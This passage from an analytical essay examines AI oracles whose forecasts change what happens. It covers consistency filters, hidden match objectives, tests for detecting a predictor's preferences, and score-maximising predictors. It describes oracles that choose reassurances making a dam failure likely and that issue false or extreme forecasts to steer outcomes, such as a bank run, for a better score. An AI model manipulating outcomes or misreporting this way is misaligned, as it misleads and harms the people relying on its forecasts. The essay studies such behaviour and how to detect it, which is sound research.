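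At the last step of the agent's life this shrinks to choosing the action a that maximises

Σ r(o) · ξ(o | h, a).

Deleting r, which plays the part of utility, leaves the sum of the probabilities of everything the agent might observe. If ξ is an ordinary probability distribution, this sum is 1 for every action, so all actions tie. The defender was right that this removes the preference, but it also removes any way to select an output. We are left with ξ, which gives the probability of an observation for any action we specify.

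If forecasts had no effects, this would be enough, because we could just print the probability. But if people react to forecasts, then announcing one is among the actions, and ξ gives a separate probability for each announcement. The chance of Y is 0.3 after silence and 0.9 after "Y happens", and ξ doesn't determine which to print. Printing the full list doesn't help, because the list is another announcement that people will react to. A commenter in 2012 considered a machine that reports the instability of its own predictions as accurately as it can, and thought that it would still be choosing an output but would be much less worrying than a machine that maximises correctness.

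The defender's own wording suggests something other than pure deletion. The stripped-down algorithm would go on "preferring" futures, but only for being probable. The obvious way to build this is to keep the arg max and choose the report R with the highest P(R happens | R is announced). It turns out that this brings a utility function back. Let u(R, w) be 1 if report R comes true in world w, and 0 if it doesn't. The expected utility of announcing R is

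Σ P(w | R is announced) · u(R, w) = P(R happens | R is announced),

where the sum runs over all possible worlds w. The worlds in which R is false contribute nothing, and each world in which R is true contributes its own probability. Choosing the report most likely to come true is therefore the same as maximising expected utility with this u. In the original example "X happens" has an expected utility of 0.1 and "Y happens" has 0.9.

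So an objective remains after all, but look at what it values.

| | X occurs | Y occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Machine announces X | 1 | 0 |
| Machine announces Y | 0 | 1 |

The table stays the same if we swap X and Y throughout. It ranks a match between report and world above a mismatch, but it does not rank X against Y.

Choosing the report most likely to come true can make a bad outcome more likely. Suppose a dam has a 70% chance of failing if the oracle is silent. If the oracle announces that the dam will fail, engineers strengthen it and the chance falls to 10%. If it announces that the dam will hold, they cancel their inspections and the chance rises to 80%. The warning would come true 10% of the time and the reassurance 20% of the time, so the oracle announces that the dam will hold, and the dam probably fails. This doesn't show that the oracle prefers the dam to hold, since the warning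 would have made that much more likely. Nor does it show that the oracle prefers a flood, since a flood makes its report false and earns it no reward. The filter with an even-chance threshold would have discarded both reports. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) makes the related point that people who ask an oracle about future risks generally want warnings that prevent what they predict.

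In *Convergence of Expected Utility For Universal AI*, the utility function takes a complete sequence of perceptions as its input. If the machine can perceive both its own report and what happened afterwards, then whether the report came true is a fact about such a sequence. A match between report and world can therefore count as part of a "future", and u is formally a utility function. On this reading, the objector was right that a utility function had emerged but wrong about its content. The defender seems to have meant by "futures" only the events being forecast, which u doesn't rank.

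Discarding inconsistent forecasts may rank futures if the machine looks beyond the present question. One reader of Karnofsky's post feared that an oracle would influence the questions people ask it later. Another replied that each question uses up the oracle's whole utility function, so it has no reason to influence later ones. That depends on whether the sum in the formula covers only the present question or includes later ones. Suppose two reports would each come true 90% of the time, but one leads to calm markets, in which each of the next ten forecasts has a 95% chance of coming true, and the other to turmoil, in which each has a 60% chance. The reports tie on the present question alone, but over all eleven questions the expected number of matches is 10.4 for calm and 6.9 for turmoil. A machine that adds up matches over its lifetime therefore ranks calm above turmoil, even though its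 table for any single question is symmetric.

### Admitting and ordering

A filter accepts or rejects each forecast, while a ranking orders the accepted forecasts from better to worse, allowing ties. The objector's wording mixed the two, because removing inconsistent reports is filtering, but replacing them with "more consistent" ones implies degrees of consistency. Choosing the report most likely to come true requires a ranking, whereas the condition p = f(p) only filters.

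In the traffic jam example, a pure filter leaves only one forecast. The chance of a jam was f(p) = 0.8 − 0.6p, so only 50% was self-consistent. Announcing 20% would have led to a 68% chance of a jam, and announcing 90% to a 26% chance. The filter rejects both, so it excludes forecasts that would make a jam more likely as well as forecasts that would make it less likely.

No utilities for "jam" and "clear road" could produce the choice of 50%. If the agency preferred one outcome, its expected utility would rise or fall steadily with the chance of a jam, so its best announcement would be at one end of the range. If it wanted a jam, it would announce 0%, which gives the highest chance it can reach, 80%. If it wanted a clear road, it would announce 100%, which brings the chance down to 20%. If it valued the two equally, every announcement would be equally good, so it would have no reason to favour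 50%. Announcing 50% does change the traffic, since the baseline chance of a jam was 70%, but an agent with a stake in the traffic would have moved that chance to 80% or 20%.

One could still call yes and no a ranking with two levels, but it ranks forecasts, not futures, and all forecasts on the same level tie. If only one forecast passes the filter, there is no tie to break, and a designer could change the result only by letting a false forecast through. When several pass, as in the founder's case, the filter does not choose among them.

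Three terms from Heitzig's paper are useful here, although he developed them for answers that are sets of probabilities. A rule is value-symmetric if it works the same way when we ask about failure instead of success. It is even-handed if it includes every self-consistent forecast, and agency-neutral if it leaves the system nothing to select. A consistency filter is value-symmetric and even-handed with any audience, but it is agency-neutral only if exactly one forecast passes.

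### What later writers add

On the case where several forecasts survive, Heitzig comes close to the objector's position, saying that choosing among them "is an act". Whichever forecast the oracle picks, it makes a decision about the founder's world on grounds that were not in her question. This seems right, but it places the decision in the rule for selecting a forecast, while the objector placed it in the discarding of inconsistent ones.

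*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* warns about an oracle programmed to give the answer most likely to become true, which is the match objective. It adds that the danger grows with the oracle's freedom in phrasing its answer. If the oracle can only report "X happens" or "Y happens", it may have no strongly self-fulfilling report to choose. If it can write any paragraph it likes, it can search through a vast number of possible reactions for one that makes its paragraph true. This shows that a symmetric objective can still produce a lot of steering, but it gives no reason to expect the steering to favour any particular event across different audiences.

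A LessWrong commenter has pushed the objector's case further, arguing that every working oracle has a drive for accuracy, because one without it would be indifferent between right and wrong answers and so would be broken. The best reply I know of in the literature is a construction in

*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) describes forecasters that reach self-consistent forecasts without counting their own influence as a gain. Such a forecaster revises its forecast repeatedly, as the founder's oracle did, and at each step it treats people's response as fixed and chooses the forecast that fits it best. The paper also presents this as a two-player game. One player chooses a forecast to match the other's beliefs, the other adjusts those beliefs to the effect of the forecast, and neither tries to influence the other.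 The game settles only at self-consistent forecasts.

In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper's AI predicts a bank run, and its forecast settles at 10% if it starts below 60% and at 90% if it starts above. They conclude that a process whose result depends on its starting point does not optimise the choice between the two forecasts for any goal. A predictor can therefore discard every inconsistent forecast without having even the match objective. The example doesn't show that all accurate predictors are like this, and they also prove, in the same paper, that a forecaster who maximises a proper score, taking its own influence into account, prefers some self-consistent forecasts to others.

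The two kinds of machine can be hard to tell apart. With the original audience, a machine that revises step by step starts from the baseline and tests X. Reporting X would make Y likely, so the machine switches to Y and stops there, because Y would stay likely. A machine that maximises the chance of a match also reports Y. In the dam example, the revising machine alternates endlessly between a warning, after which the dam would probably hold, and a reassurance, after which it would probably fail. The maximising machine announces that the dam will hold, because that forecast has a 20% chance of being right, compared with 10% for a warning.

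## Choose a test that separates preference from likelihood

The dam case revealed a difference between two machines that had behaved identically over X and Y. A judge of a real predictor can't count on finding such a case by luck, so she has to decide what to look for. Economics, computer science and philosophy have several tests for a ranking of futures that is more than an estimate of likelihood. For some predictors, these tests give different results even when the judge has the full source code.

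### Do the choices form an ordering?

Economists often infer preferences from choices. A shopper who takes an apple when she could have had a pear reveals that she finds the apple at least as desirable. One choice proves little, so economists look for a consistent ranking across many. The ranking should be complete, meaning she can compare any two fruits, even if she finds them equally desirable. It should be transitive, so if she ranks apples above pears and pears above plums, she ranks apples above plums. It also should not depend on which other fruits are available. If she picks an apple from a bowl of apples, pears and plums, she should still pick an apple after someone removes the plums.

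The test is attractive because the judge needs no theory of how the shopper or the machine works inside. A filter that only checks consistency fails the test because it accepts forecasts without ranking them. We could treat each rejected forecast as an option that was not chosen, but then the ranking of events reverses when the audience changes, as it did for X and Y.

A selection rule can look like a preference. Suppose the founder's oracle tries numbers in ascending order, so it announces a 10% chance of success. If the judge forbids that number, it announces 80%, and if she forbids 80% as well, it announces 90%. These choices are complete, transitive and independent of the menu, and they always put the lower chance of success first, so the judge would conclude that the oracle wants startups to fail. But if she asks about the chance of failure instead, the same program puts the lower chance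 of failure first and seems to favour success.

A cautious designer might have the oracle take the middle forecast, or the lower of the two middle ones when there is an even number of forecasts. That rule picks 80% from the founder's three. If the judge then forbids 90%, the oracle switches to 10%, even though it had not picked 90%. The rule that revises from the baseline can pick different forecasts for two founders from the same three. So neither rule yields an ordering of outcomes. The rule that picks the forecast with the highest chance of success does yield one, and rewording the question doesn't change it.

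### What would it give up?

We learn how much people care about something from what they will give up for it, and a predictor can give up accuracy. An obvious test is therefore whether the oracle would issue a forecast it expects to be wrong if doing so led to a future it favoured.

A choice between equally accurate forecasts can't show whether the oracle prefers some futures, because it gives up no accuracy whichever one it picks. The choice is consistent with a strong preference, a weak one or none. Even theories of ideal agents allow for choices that express no preference. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), a paper mostly by researchers at the AI company DeepMind, assumes that when several ways of deciding have the same expected utility, the agent always takes the first in some fixed order. The order isn't part of what the agent values, and is there to stop it from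 switching for no reason. A loop that runs through forecasts from 0 to 100 sets an order of this kind.

For this test, the judge has to offer a forecast that is less accurate but leads to a better outcome. In the founder's case, that forecast is 100%. If the oracle announces 90%, her chance of success is 90%. If it announces 100%, her chance is 95%, so the oracle has given up five points of accuracy for a higher chance that she succeeds.

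A small reward for success is much harder to detect. Suppose an oracle maximises a thousandth of the founder's chance of success minus the squared gap between its forecast and that chance. Near 90%, raising the forecast slightly brings a roughly proportional gain, while the penalty grows with the square of the change, so a small enough overstatement always raises the oracle's total. This oracle announces about 90.7%, and the founder's chance is then about 90.5%. A judge with only the record of successes and failures would need more than a hundred thousand similar cases to notice the gap.

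A bare filter never gives up accuracy to get a particular future, because it discards every inaccurate forecast. The same is true of a filter with any selection rule, including the oracle that takes the best chance of success, even though its program compares success with failure. A purchasing officer who never accepts a worse bid, but gives his brother the contract whenever two bids are equal, would similarly pass an audit that looked only for overpayment. One way to detect such favoritism is to test whether the oracle will give up something other than accuracy, such as computing time. An oracle that searches for the best of the true forecasts has to find all three, whereas one that takes the lowest can stop at the first, so a judge could see whether an oracle keeps searching when computing time is expensive.

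Sacrificing accuracy isn't conclusive evidence of a preference either. The machine that announced that the dam would hold had calculated a four-in-five chance of being wrong, and it had no preference about whether the dam held. A judge who finds inaccurate forecasts needs to check whether they lean towards the same outcome with different audiences.

### What would make it forecast differently?

Kenton and colleagues look for preferences by asking what would change a system's behaviour. They count a system as an agent if it would act differently were its actions to have different effects. A rock that fits a pipe perfectly may block it, but the rock would not change if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would change that price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

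Their worked example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy, and a quarter of the time it slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse goes right, it finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and if it goes left, with probability 0.3. If the cheese is instead on the left 90% of the time, the two probabilities swap, and a mouse that has had time to learn this goes left.

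The road agency's consistency filter adapts in the same way. With f(p) = 0.8 − 0.6p, it announced a 50% chance of a jam. If drivers respond half as strongly, f(p) becomes 0.8 − 0.3p, and the only self-consistent forecast is 0.8/1.3, or about 62%. The agency announces this new figure, and a jam becomes more likely. In both cases, the forecast equals the chance of a jam. By this test, the filter pursues a match between its forecast and the actual chance of a jam.

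But the agency may also care about jams. Kenton and colleagues have a procedure for separating what an agent values for its own sake from what it values as a means. For the mouse, the procedure removes the link between its position and the cheese, for example by making the cheese equally likely to turn up wherever the mouse goes. If the mouse then stops responding to changes in the ice, it cared about its position only because of the cheese. For the agency, the procedure removes the link between the jam and the match by letting every forecast pass the filter. The drivers then have no effect on what the filter does, so the jam mattered only as a means to a match.

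The same operation separates the founder's oracles. Suppose every number from 0% to 100% passes. The oracle that takes the best chance of success now announces 100%, because this gives the founder a 95% chance. If the judge replaces the investors with people who do the opposite of what a forecast suggests, this oracle announces 0%. With either group, the oracle that tries numbers in ascending order announces 0%, and the one that revises from the baseline stays at its starting point of 40%. Only the first oracle changes its announcement to give the founder the best chance of success, so by this test only it has a preference about her future.

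Kenton and colleagues also require that the adapting stop once the action has no effects. This is easy to test on a predictor. The tester asks for a forecast and keeps it sealed until after the event, so that it cannot affect the outcome. A predictor whose only goal was to prevent traffic jams would have no reason to choose one sealed number over another. An ordinary forecaster would still write 70% when the chance of a jam was 70% and 40% when it was 40%.

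The verdict depends on what the judge includes in her model. If she leaves out the cheese, the procedure labels the mouse's position as its utility, and the mouse appears to value being in the right-hand square. If she leaves out the match and models only the forecast and the traffic, she finds no agent, because the agency's forecast still tracks the traffic from inside the envelope and so violates the second condition. Kenton and colleagues accept this, and say that whether something is a decision or a utility is relative to the chosen variables.

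The result also depends on what counts as part of the system. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the old thermostat still switches it on when the room is cold, so the thermostat alone is not an agent. Its designers would have built it differently had they known, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Kenton and colleagues similarly conclude that in most systems that learn by trial and error, the training process adapts but the finished program, whose behaviour is fixed, generally does not. A filter adapts by itself if it estimates f afresh for each audience, but not if it looks up f in a fixed table, although the people who maintain the table might adapt.

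The revising machine and the maximising machine looked alike over X and Y, but they behave differently again if the judge changes the figures for the dam. Suppose a warning would now come true 20% of the time and a reassurance 10%. The maximising machine switches from reassurance to warning. The revising machine still alternates between the two, because either forecast, once made, would probably be false. It matches its forecast to the world when it can, but it doesn't choose one forecast over another for being more likely to come true.

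### Does the list follow the basket?

Philosophers have distinguished belief from desire by asking which side should change when a person's mind and the world don't match. The standard illustration is from Anscombe's *Intention* (1957). A man goes shopping with a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he puts in his basket. The two lists may contain the same words. If the detective's list doesn't match the basket, he corrects the list. If the shopper's doesn't, he should change what is in the basket. Similarly, a belief should change to fit the world, while a desire leads a person to change the world to fit it. Philosophers now call this a difference in "direction of fit" (Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, entry on *Intention*).

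A self-fulfilling forecast makes the detective's list hard to distinguish from a shopping list. Suppose the shopper can read the detective's notes and buys whatever they say. The detective writes "butter", the shopper buys butter, and the list is correct. The detective has done his job, but he has also determined what was bought. When the list and the basket differ, we can usually see who corrects the mistake. Here they never differ, so we can't tell that way who was responsible for the match.

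We can still examine the corrections the oracle makes before it announces anything. The agency's program drafts 70%, calculates that this would lead to 38%, and changes the draft. It never keeps the draft and tries to make the traffic match it, so it behaves like the detective. The aim of making the list and the basket agree has no direction of fit of its own, since correcting either one would achieve it. This is why one side of the 2012 dispute saw the match utility as a desire and the other saw it as plain accuracy.

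When several forecasts would stay true, the draft needs no correction, so direction of fit can't be used to tell whether the choice among them shows a preference. Another of Anscombe's criteria helps more. If someone says "I am going to the shop", we can ask why and expect a reason for going, but if she says "I am going to sneeze", she can only answer with evidence that she will. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Anscombe held that a first-person statement about a future action expresses an intention, and not just a prediction, if this "Why?" applies to it.

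One test is to ask why the founder's oracle said 10% and not 90%. The evidence can't explain the choice, since it supports both forecasts equally well. An oracle that picks the forecast with the best chance of success would choose it because the founder does better that way, which is a reason for acting. An oracle that tries numbers in ascending order says 10% because its search began at zero. That is neither evidence nor a reason for acting, so the choice expresses no intention. This criterion needs care, however, because *A guide to Anscombe’s Intention, §§1-31* reads Anscombe's early sections as implying that one can't explain the difference between intention and prediction through the difference between reasons for action and justifications for belief, at least not at that stage of the argument.

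### When evidence cannot settle the forecast

David Velleman, in his 1989 essay *Epistemic Freedom*, argued that this gap in the evidence makes people feel free. Fernandes (2016), in *Varieties of Epistemic Freedom*, explains Velleman's argument with the example of a doctor who tells a patient where the nurse will take him. The nurse takes the patient wherever the doctor says. The doctor may have conclusive evidence of what will happen, including evidence about what he is about to say. But part of that evidence, the nurse's obedience, shows that the doctor would have been right about any other reasonable destination too. He can therefore affirm any of several incompatible predictions "without risk of being wrong", which Velleman calls epistemic freedom.

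The bank analyst is in the same position as the doctor. Everything known about her may indicate that she will announce a 2% chance of failure and that the bank will survive. But the same evidence includes how depositors would react to her forecast, and their reactions show that 95% would also have been correct.

Velleman went on to say that decisions are beliefs of this kind. Suppose Tamsin is drawn both to going to bed and to staying up reading. She also wants to know what she is doing as she does it, so if she believes that she will stay up, her wish to be right may lead her to do so. Her belief then causes her to stay up, she knows that it does, and on his account this belief is her decision. If he is right, choosing among self-fulfilling forecasts looks a lot like deciding, which would support the objector of 2012.

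Several philosophers have denied that knowing a belief would come true if you formed it is a reason to form it. Fernandes cites Paul Grice, Rae Langton and Kieran Setiya, and adapts a case of Langton's. A boy, Carlo, notices that he gets whatever he believes Santa will bring, because his mother finds out what he expects and buys it. If he believed he would get a toy bear, he would get one. But he has no evidence now that he will get a bear or a train, so believing either would be wishful thinking, even after he learns what his mother does.

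This seems right about beliefs, but it matters less for an oracle's announcements. Before it speaks, the founder's oracle only has to believe that she would have a 90% chance if it said so, and it has good evidence for this. It doesn't have to believe that she already has that chance. It still has to choose what to say, and Heitzig would call that choice an act.

Fernandes makes two further objections that do carry over. If Tamsin's partner tells her that she will go to bed, she may believe him, and that belief may then cause her to go. She has epistemic freedom over an ordinary belief that she took from someone else. In the same way, an oracle that copies a rival's 95% forecast about the bank issues a self-fulfilling forecast without having decided anything. The other objection concerns a man who is so terrified of crocodiles that he can't picture himself swimming in a river full of them,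 but so stubborn that if he believed he would swim there, he would. He can't form that belief, and he doesn't feel free to swim. An oracle that always stops at the lowest self-consistent number is much like him. A 90% forecast would have been correct, but its program could never have issued one.

So Velleman's essay does not show that whatever settles the forecast in such cases is a preference. According to Fernandes, Velleman holds that a belief must meet further conditions to be a decision, such as arising from a desire.

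Fernandes favours explanations by ignorance, which she finds in work by Isaac Levi and Tomis Kapitan. On these views, a person can deliberate only while she doesn't know what she will choose. An oracle that has already predicted its own output would therefore not be deliberating, even if other forecasts would also have come true. By contrast, *Prediction and Decision* (2026) disputes the idea, which it traces to Kant, that prediction and decision belong to isolated standpoints, so that anyone who combines them is in bad faith. If the two can be combined, an oracle's prediction might also be a decision.

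### The same choices with different beliefs and desires

Each of these tests relies on what the predictor does or would do. There are two mathematical reasons to doubt that its behaviour can establish what it prefers.

One comes from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, which Bolker (1967) gave a mathematical foundation in *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability*. The theory derives an agent's probabilities and utilities from its ranking of events, including its own actions. These numbers are not unique. Abram Demski's post *probability is real and value is complex* represents each event as an arrow, with probability along one axis and probability times utility along the other. Rotating all the arrows together, within limits, changes both the probabilities and the utilities but leaves the ranking unchanged.

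Suppose an oracle announces either a high or a low forecast for a startup, each with probability 0.5. The startup succeeds 80% of the time after a high forecast and 20% of the time after a low one. The oracle assigns a utility of 1 to success and −1 to failure. We can multiply the probability of every outcome by 1.5 if it includes success and by 0.5 if it includes failure, then divide the utilities by the same numbers. The new probabilities still add up to 1.

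| | Original numbers | Transformed numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of announcing the high forecast | 50% | 65% |
| Chance of success after the high forecast | 80% | 92% |
| Chance of success after the low forecast | 20% | 43% |
| Utility of success | 1 | 0.67 |
| Utility of failure | −1 | −2 |
| Expected utility of the high forecast | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| Expected utility of the low forecast | −0.60 | −0.86 |

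An event with expected utility V now has expected utility V/(1 + V/2). This rises whenever V rises, so the order of events is the same in both columns. The original oracle gives success and failure equal chances overall, and likes success as much as it dislikes failure. The transformed oracle thinks success is three times as likely as failure, and dislikes failure much more than it likes success. We could not tell the two apart from any choice between events.

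An oracle that was indifferent between all events stays indifferent under every such transformation, because equal values remain equal. The ambiguity is therefore about how much of a choice to attribute to belief and how much to desire, and it can't remove a real ranking of events. Unlike most agents, a predictor also prints probabilities. If it prints 80% and success follows 80% of the time, the first column is the natural reading, but only if we assume that the oracle prints what it believes.

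Some of Demski's readers thought the rotation was just a trick. One preferred to derive probabilities first, from the requirement that beliefs be coherent, so that they don't depend on preferences. Demski told another that some axioms do rule the rotation out, but that he considered this cheating. Even those axioms may leave more freedom than they seem to. *realism and representations in decision theory* points out that a probability that is "unique" in the usual sense need not be the only measure of belief that yields the same preferences. For example, we could replace every probability p with 9p + 1, so that certainty scores 10. If we multiply this by the utility u and then subtract u, we get 9pu, which ranks options the same way as pu.

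Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked whether a machine could learn what people want by watching them. Because people make mistakes, the machine has to infer both a reward function, which gives the value of each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns rewards into behaviour with whatever biases the person has. They proved that any reward function fits any behaviour, given a suitable planner. The proof takes one line, since the planner can ignore the reward and produce the observed behaviour.

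An oracle that always tells the founder 10% may want her to fail and be good at getting its way. Or it may want her to succeed and choose the worst available means every time, or it may want nothing and simply print 10%. All three accounts fit everything it does. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simple explanations doesn't rule out the strange ones, because reversing both the reward and the planner adds almost nothing to the length of the description, and some degenerate accounts are shorter than the sensible one. They conclude that an observer needs assumptions about what counts as reasonable that she can't derive from the observations.

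Kenton and colleagues explicitly assume that agents maximise their expected utility. Without this assumption, their procedure could still detect that an oracle's forecasts depend on how they affect success, but not whether the oracle favoured or opposed success.

### Which test to use

The table shows whether, under each test, the oracle prefers one of the founder's futures to the other. This is the question that divided the 2012 thread, applied to the founder.

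| | Filter alone | Filter, lowest number first | Filter, best chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering of choices | No | Yes, until the judge rewords the question | Yes |
| Sacrifice of accuracy | No | No | No |
| Adaptation | No, only for the match | No, only for the match | Yes |
| Direction of fit, with Anscombe's "Why?" | No | No | Yes, in choosing among true forecasts |

The tests all give the same result for the bare filter, but they give different results for the lowest-number rule and the best-chance rule. Someone who checks only for an ordering will see a preference in the lowest-number rule, although it has none. The programmers did write a preference into the best-chance rule, but someone who checks only for sacrifice will miss it.

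A judge who wants to know what the system will do should rely mainly on adaptation, which she can test by experiment. It tells her whether the forecasts will keep favouring the same outcome when the audience or the wording changes. Armstrong and Mindermann's result should trouble her less than it would trouble someone trying to give the oracle what it wants. An oracle that skilfully seeks failure issues the same forecasts as one that seeks success but acts against its own aim, so she doesn't need to tell them apart. She still has to test the system on new audiences, because explanations that fit all its past forecasts may imply different predictions about the next one.

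It is also worth testing whether the oracle will sacrifice accuracy for an outcome it prefers, because an oracle willing to lie has more influence over what happens. If it chooses only among true forecasts, it can move the founder's chance only within the range of 10% to 90%. If it will also lie, it can reach 5% or 95%. A lying oracle could also have secured nearly £2 million, instead of nothing, from the donor who always gave £1 less than the charity predicted.

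## Check whether the forecast is chosen for its score

An oracle with no preferences about startups or donations may also give false forecasts. If it chooses each forecast for the score it expects after the forecast has had its effect, a false forecast can score higher than a true one because it may make the event easier to predict. Such a system is a score-maximising predictor, and unlike a bare consistency filter, it ranks the forecasts it could give.

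### Two ways to lower the penalty

If people react to the announcement, the chance of the event is f(p), and the expected squared penalty becomes

(p − f(p))² + f(p)(1 − f(p)).

The first term measures the forecast's error. The second measures how unpredictable the event is once people have heard the forecast, from zero if the event is certain or impossible to 0.25 if its chance is 50%. An ordinary forecaster can reduce only the error, but a score-maximising predictor can reduce either term. It will make a larger error if that makes the event predictable enough. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that most research on scoring rules assumes forecasts have no effect, and that McCarthy stated this assumption explicitly in 1956.

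Suppose, with invented numbers, that a concert has a 40% chance of selling out if nobody publishes a forecast. People are more likely to book if they expect a full house, so announcing p changes the chance to f(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p. The only self-consistent forecast is 40%, which has an expected penalty of 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. Putting this f into the formula cancels the squared terms and leaves a penalty of 0.20 + 0.1p, so the predictor does best by announcing 0%. The concert then sells out 20% of the time. The forecast's error adds 0.04 to the penalty, but the unpredictability of the outcome adds only 0.16 instead of 0.24, so the total falls to 0.20.

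The predictor misreports less if the audience reacts less. With f(p) = 0.36 + 0.1p, the self-consistent forecast is still 40%, but the report with the best expected score is 38.75%, which makes the true chance about 39.9%. Reporting 38.75% instead of 40% improves the predictor's expected score by only about 0.0001.

It does this because a forecast gives the forecaster a stake in the event. Someone who has announced 40% pays 0.36 if the concert sells out and 0.16 if it doesn't, so she is better off if it doesn't. A human forecaster can usually only hope. The predictor can lower its forecast a little, which makes a sell-out less likely. The first small step costs almost nothing, because the error term grows with the square of the error, while the benefit grows in proportion to the step. The predictor stops when a further step would cost as much as it gains. Setting the derivative of the penalty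 to zero gives

p − f(p) = f′(p) × (p − 0.5),

where f′(p) is the slope of f. In words, the error equals the audience's responsiveness times the forecast's distance from 50%. The condition holds for any best report strictly between 0 and 1. In the first concert example no such report is best, so the predictor goes all the way to 0%.

When people act against a forecast, the predictor exaggerates instead. On a quieter bridge than the road agency's, with f(p) = 0.6 − 0.6p, the self-consistent forecast is a 37.5% chance of a jam. A score-maximising agency announces about 41%, which deters enough drivers to lower the chance to about 35%. On the original bridge, it announces the self-consistent forecast of 50%, because that forecast scores the same whether or not there is a jam.

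### Predictable failure and predictable success

The founder's startup is an example of how this affects the ranking of outcomes. The table uses the response function from her case to calculate the expected penalty for several announcements.

| Forecast | Her chance of success | Cost of error | Cost of unpredictability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 0.0025 | 0.0475 | 0.05 |
| 10% | 10% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
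| 40% | 31% | 0.008 | 0.213 | 0.22 |
| 80% | 80% | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 90% | 90% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 100% | 95% | 0.0025 | 0.0475 | 0.05 |

The predictor will announce either 0% or 100%, which are both false and score equally well. If its designers also allow only self-consistent forecasts, 10% and 90% tie. In both cases, the score favors neither near-certain success nor near-certain failure.

Heitzig's numbers are symmetric. Usually one outcome is easier to predict, and it may be the bad one. The bank in the earlier example fails with probability 2% if depositors stay calm and 95% if they panic. The expected penalties are about 0.02 and 0.05, so the predictor announces 2% and the bank survives. But if a weaker bank fails 10% of the time even when depositors stay calm, the expected penalty is 0.09 for the calm forecast and still about 0.05 for the panic forecast. The same predictor then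 announces 95%, which very probably ruins the bank.

In the newspaper example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a predictor scored by the squared penalty would likewise announce that a bank run is certain. The chance of a run would then be 94.6% and the expected penalty 0.054, compared with 0.09 for a truthful forecast of 10%.

Other proper scoring rules can favour one outcome directly. Suppose the company running the founder's oracle gives it one point whenever a startup succeeds, and then subtracts the squared penalty. If forecasts have no effect on success, the oracle receives the bonus equally often whatever it says, so the rule is still proper and honest forecasts still score best. If forecasts do affect success, the rule also rewards the oracle for making success more likely. Announcing 100% now has an expected score of 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90, while announcing 0% has an expected score of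 0.05 − 0.05 = 0. A designer who checked only that the rule was proper would not notice this incentive.

### What a better scoring rule can achieve

Oesterheld and colleagues model an expert, either a person or an AI system, who knows the response function, and a principal who doesn't know it but chooses the scoring rule. They call a report "performatively optimal" if it gives the best expected score once its effects are counted. They treat self-consistency as the standard of honesty, since a self-consistent report states what the expert believes after making it.

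They build on a theorem that Gneiting and Raftery published in 2007. Let G(p) be the expected score of a forecast p that turns out to be correct, and let g be the slope of G. For one event, the expected score of reporting p when the true chance is q is

G(p) + g(p)(q − p).

The rule is strictly proper exactly when the curve of G bends upwards everywhere. Such a curve is highest at one end of any range, so among several self-consistent forecasts for one event, the best is always either the lowest or the highest. This pull towards extremes therefore occurs with every strictly proper rule, not just the squared penalty. The slope g(p) is the forecaster's stake, which is her score if the event happens minus her score if it doesn't.

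Their first result is that no strictly proper rule always rewards honesty. For any such rule and any forecast strictly between 0 and 1, there is an audience for which that forecast is the only self-consistent one but another report scores better. Take 40% as the forecast. If the audience makes every forecast come true, so that f(p) = p, some forecast more extreme than 40% scores better than 40%. If the audience is then made very slightly less responsive, so that only 40% remains self-consistent, the scores hardly change and the extreme forecast still scores better.

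Such audiences are not rare. The paper proves that, under fairly mild conditions, if a smooth response function is drawn at random, an optimal report between the extremes has zero probability of being self-consistent. For one event, such a report could be self-consistent only if the audience's response or the forecaster's stake vanished at exactly that forecast, as the stake did at 50% on the original bridge.

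How large can the error be? The general version of the earlier condition is

p − f(p) = f′(p) × g(p)/g′(p).

The error therefore equals the audience's responsiveness times the stake, divided by the rate at which the stake changes with the forecast. Under the squared penalty, if k is the largest slope of f in either direction, the error is at most k/2. If k is below 1, the report also lies within k/(2(1 − k)) of the self-consistent forecast. For the first concert, k is 0.5, so these limits are 25 and 50 percentage points, and the actual figures were 20 and 40.

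With only two outcomes, the principal can make the error as small as she likes by using a rule with g(p) = e^(Kp) and choosing a large K. For this rule, g/g′ is 1/K at every forecast, so the error can never exceed k/K. To keep the first concert forecast within one percentage point of the truth, she needs K = 50.

The drawback is that the rule penalizes mistakes very unevenly. With K = 50, the penalty for a small mistake about an event with a two-in-three chance is roughly 4,000 times the penalty for the same mistake about an event with an even chance. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that it is unrealistic to pay a human expert millions of dollars in one case and a few cents in the other. An AI model trained this way might become much worse at forecasts near 50%. The researchers also prove that every rule with such a guarantee has this defect, and that the imbalance grows exponentially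 as the permitted error shrinks.

Under this rule, the predictor still scores better if the event happens, whatever it has announced, because e^(Kp) is always positive. With K = 50, the founder's oracle would announce about 94%, which would give her about a 93% chance of success. If the company instead applied the rule to forecasts of failure, the oracle would favor forecasts that make her failure more likely. In both cases, the forecast would nearly match the resulting chance.

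With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule guarantees even a nearly honest forecast. Whatever proper rule the principal picks for a three-way election, there is some audience for which every optimal forecast is wrong by more than a certain amount. When the audience's responsiveness is small, that amount grows at least in proportion to it. The principal can shrink the error by limiting how strongly people react to the forecast.

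*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) also found that proper rules can reward manipulation, but it constructed a simple class of rules that avoids this in its own model, which includes audits. This more hopeful result doesn't conflict with the later impossibility proof, because the model covers only two outcomes and particular shapes of response.

### How large the errors are in simulations

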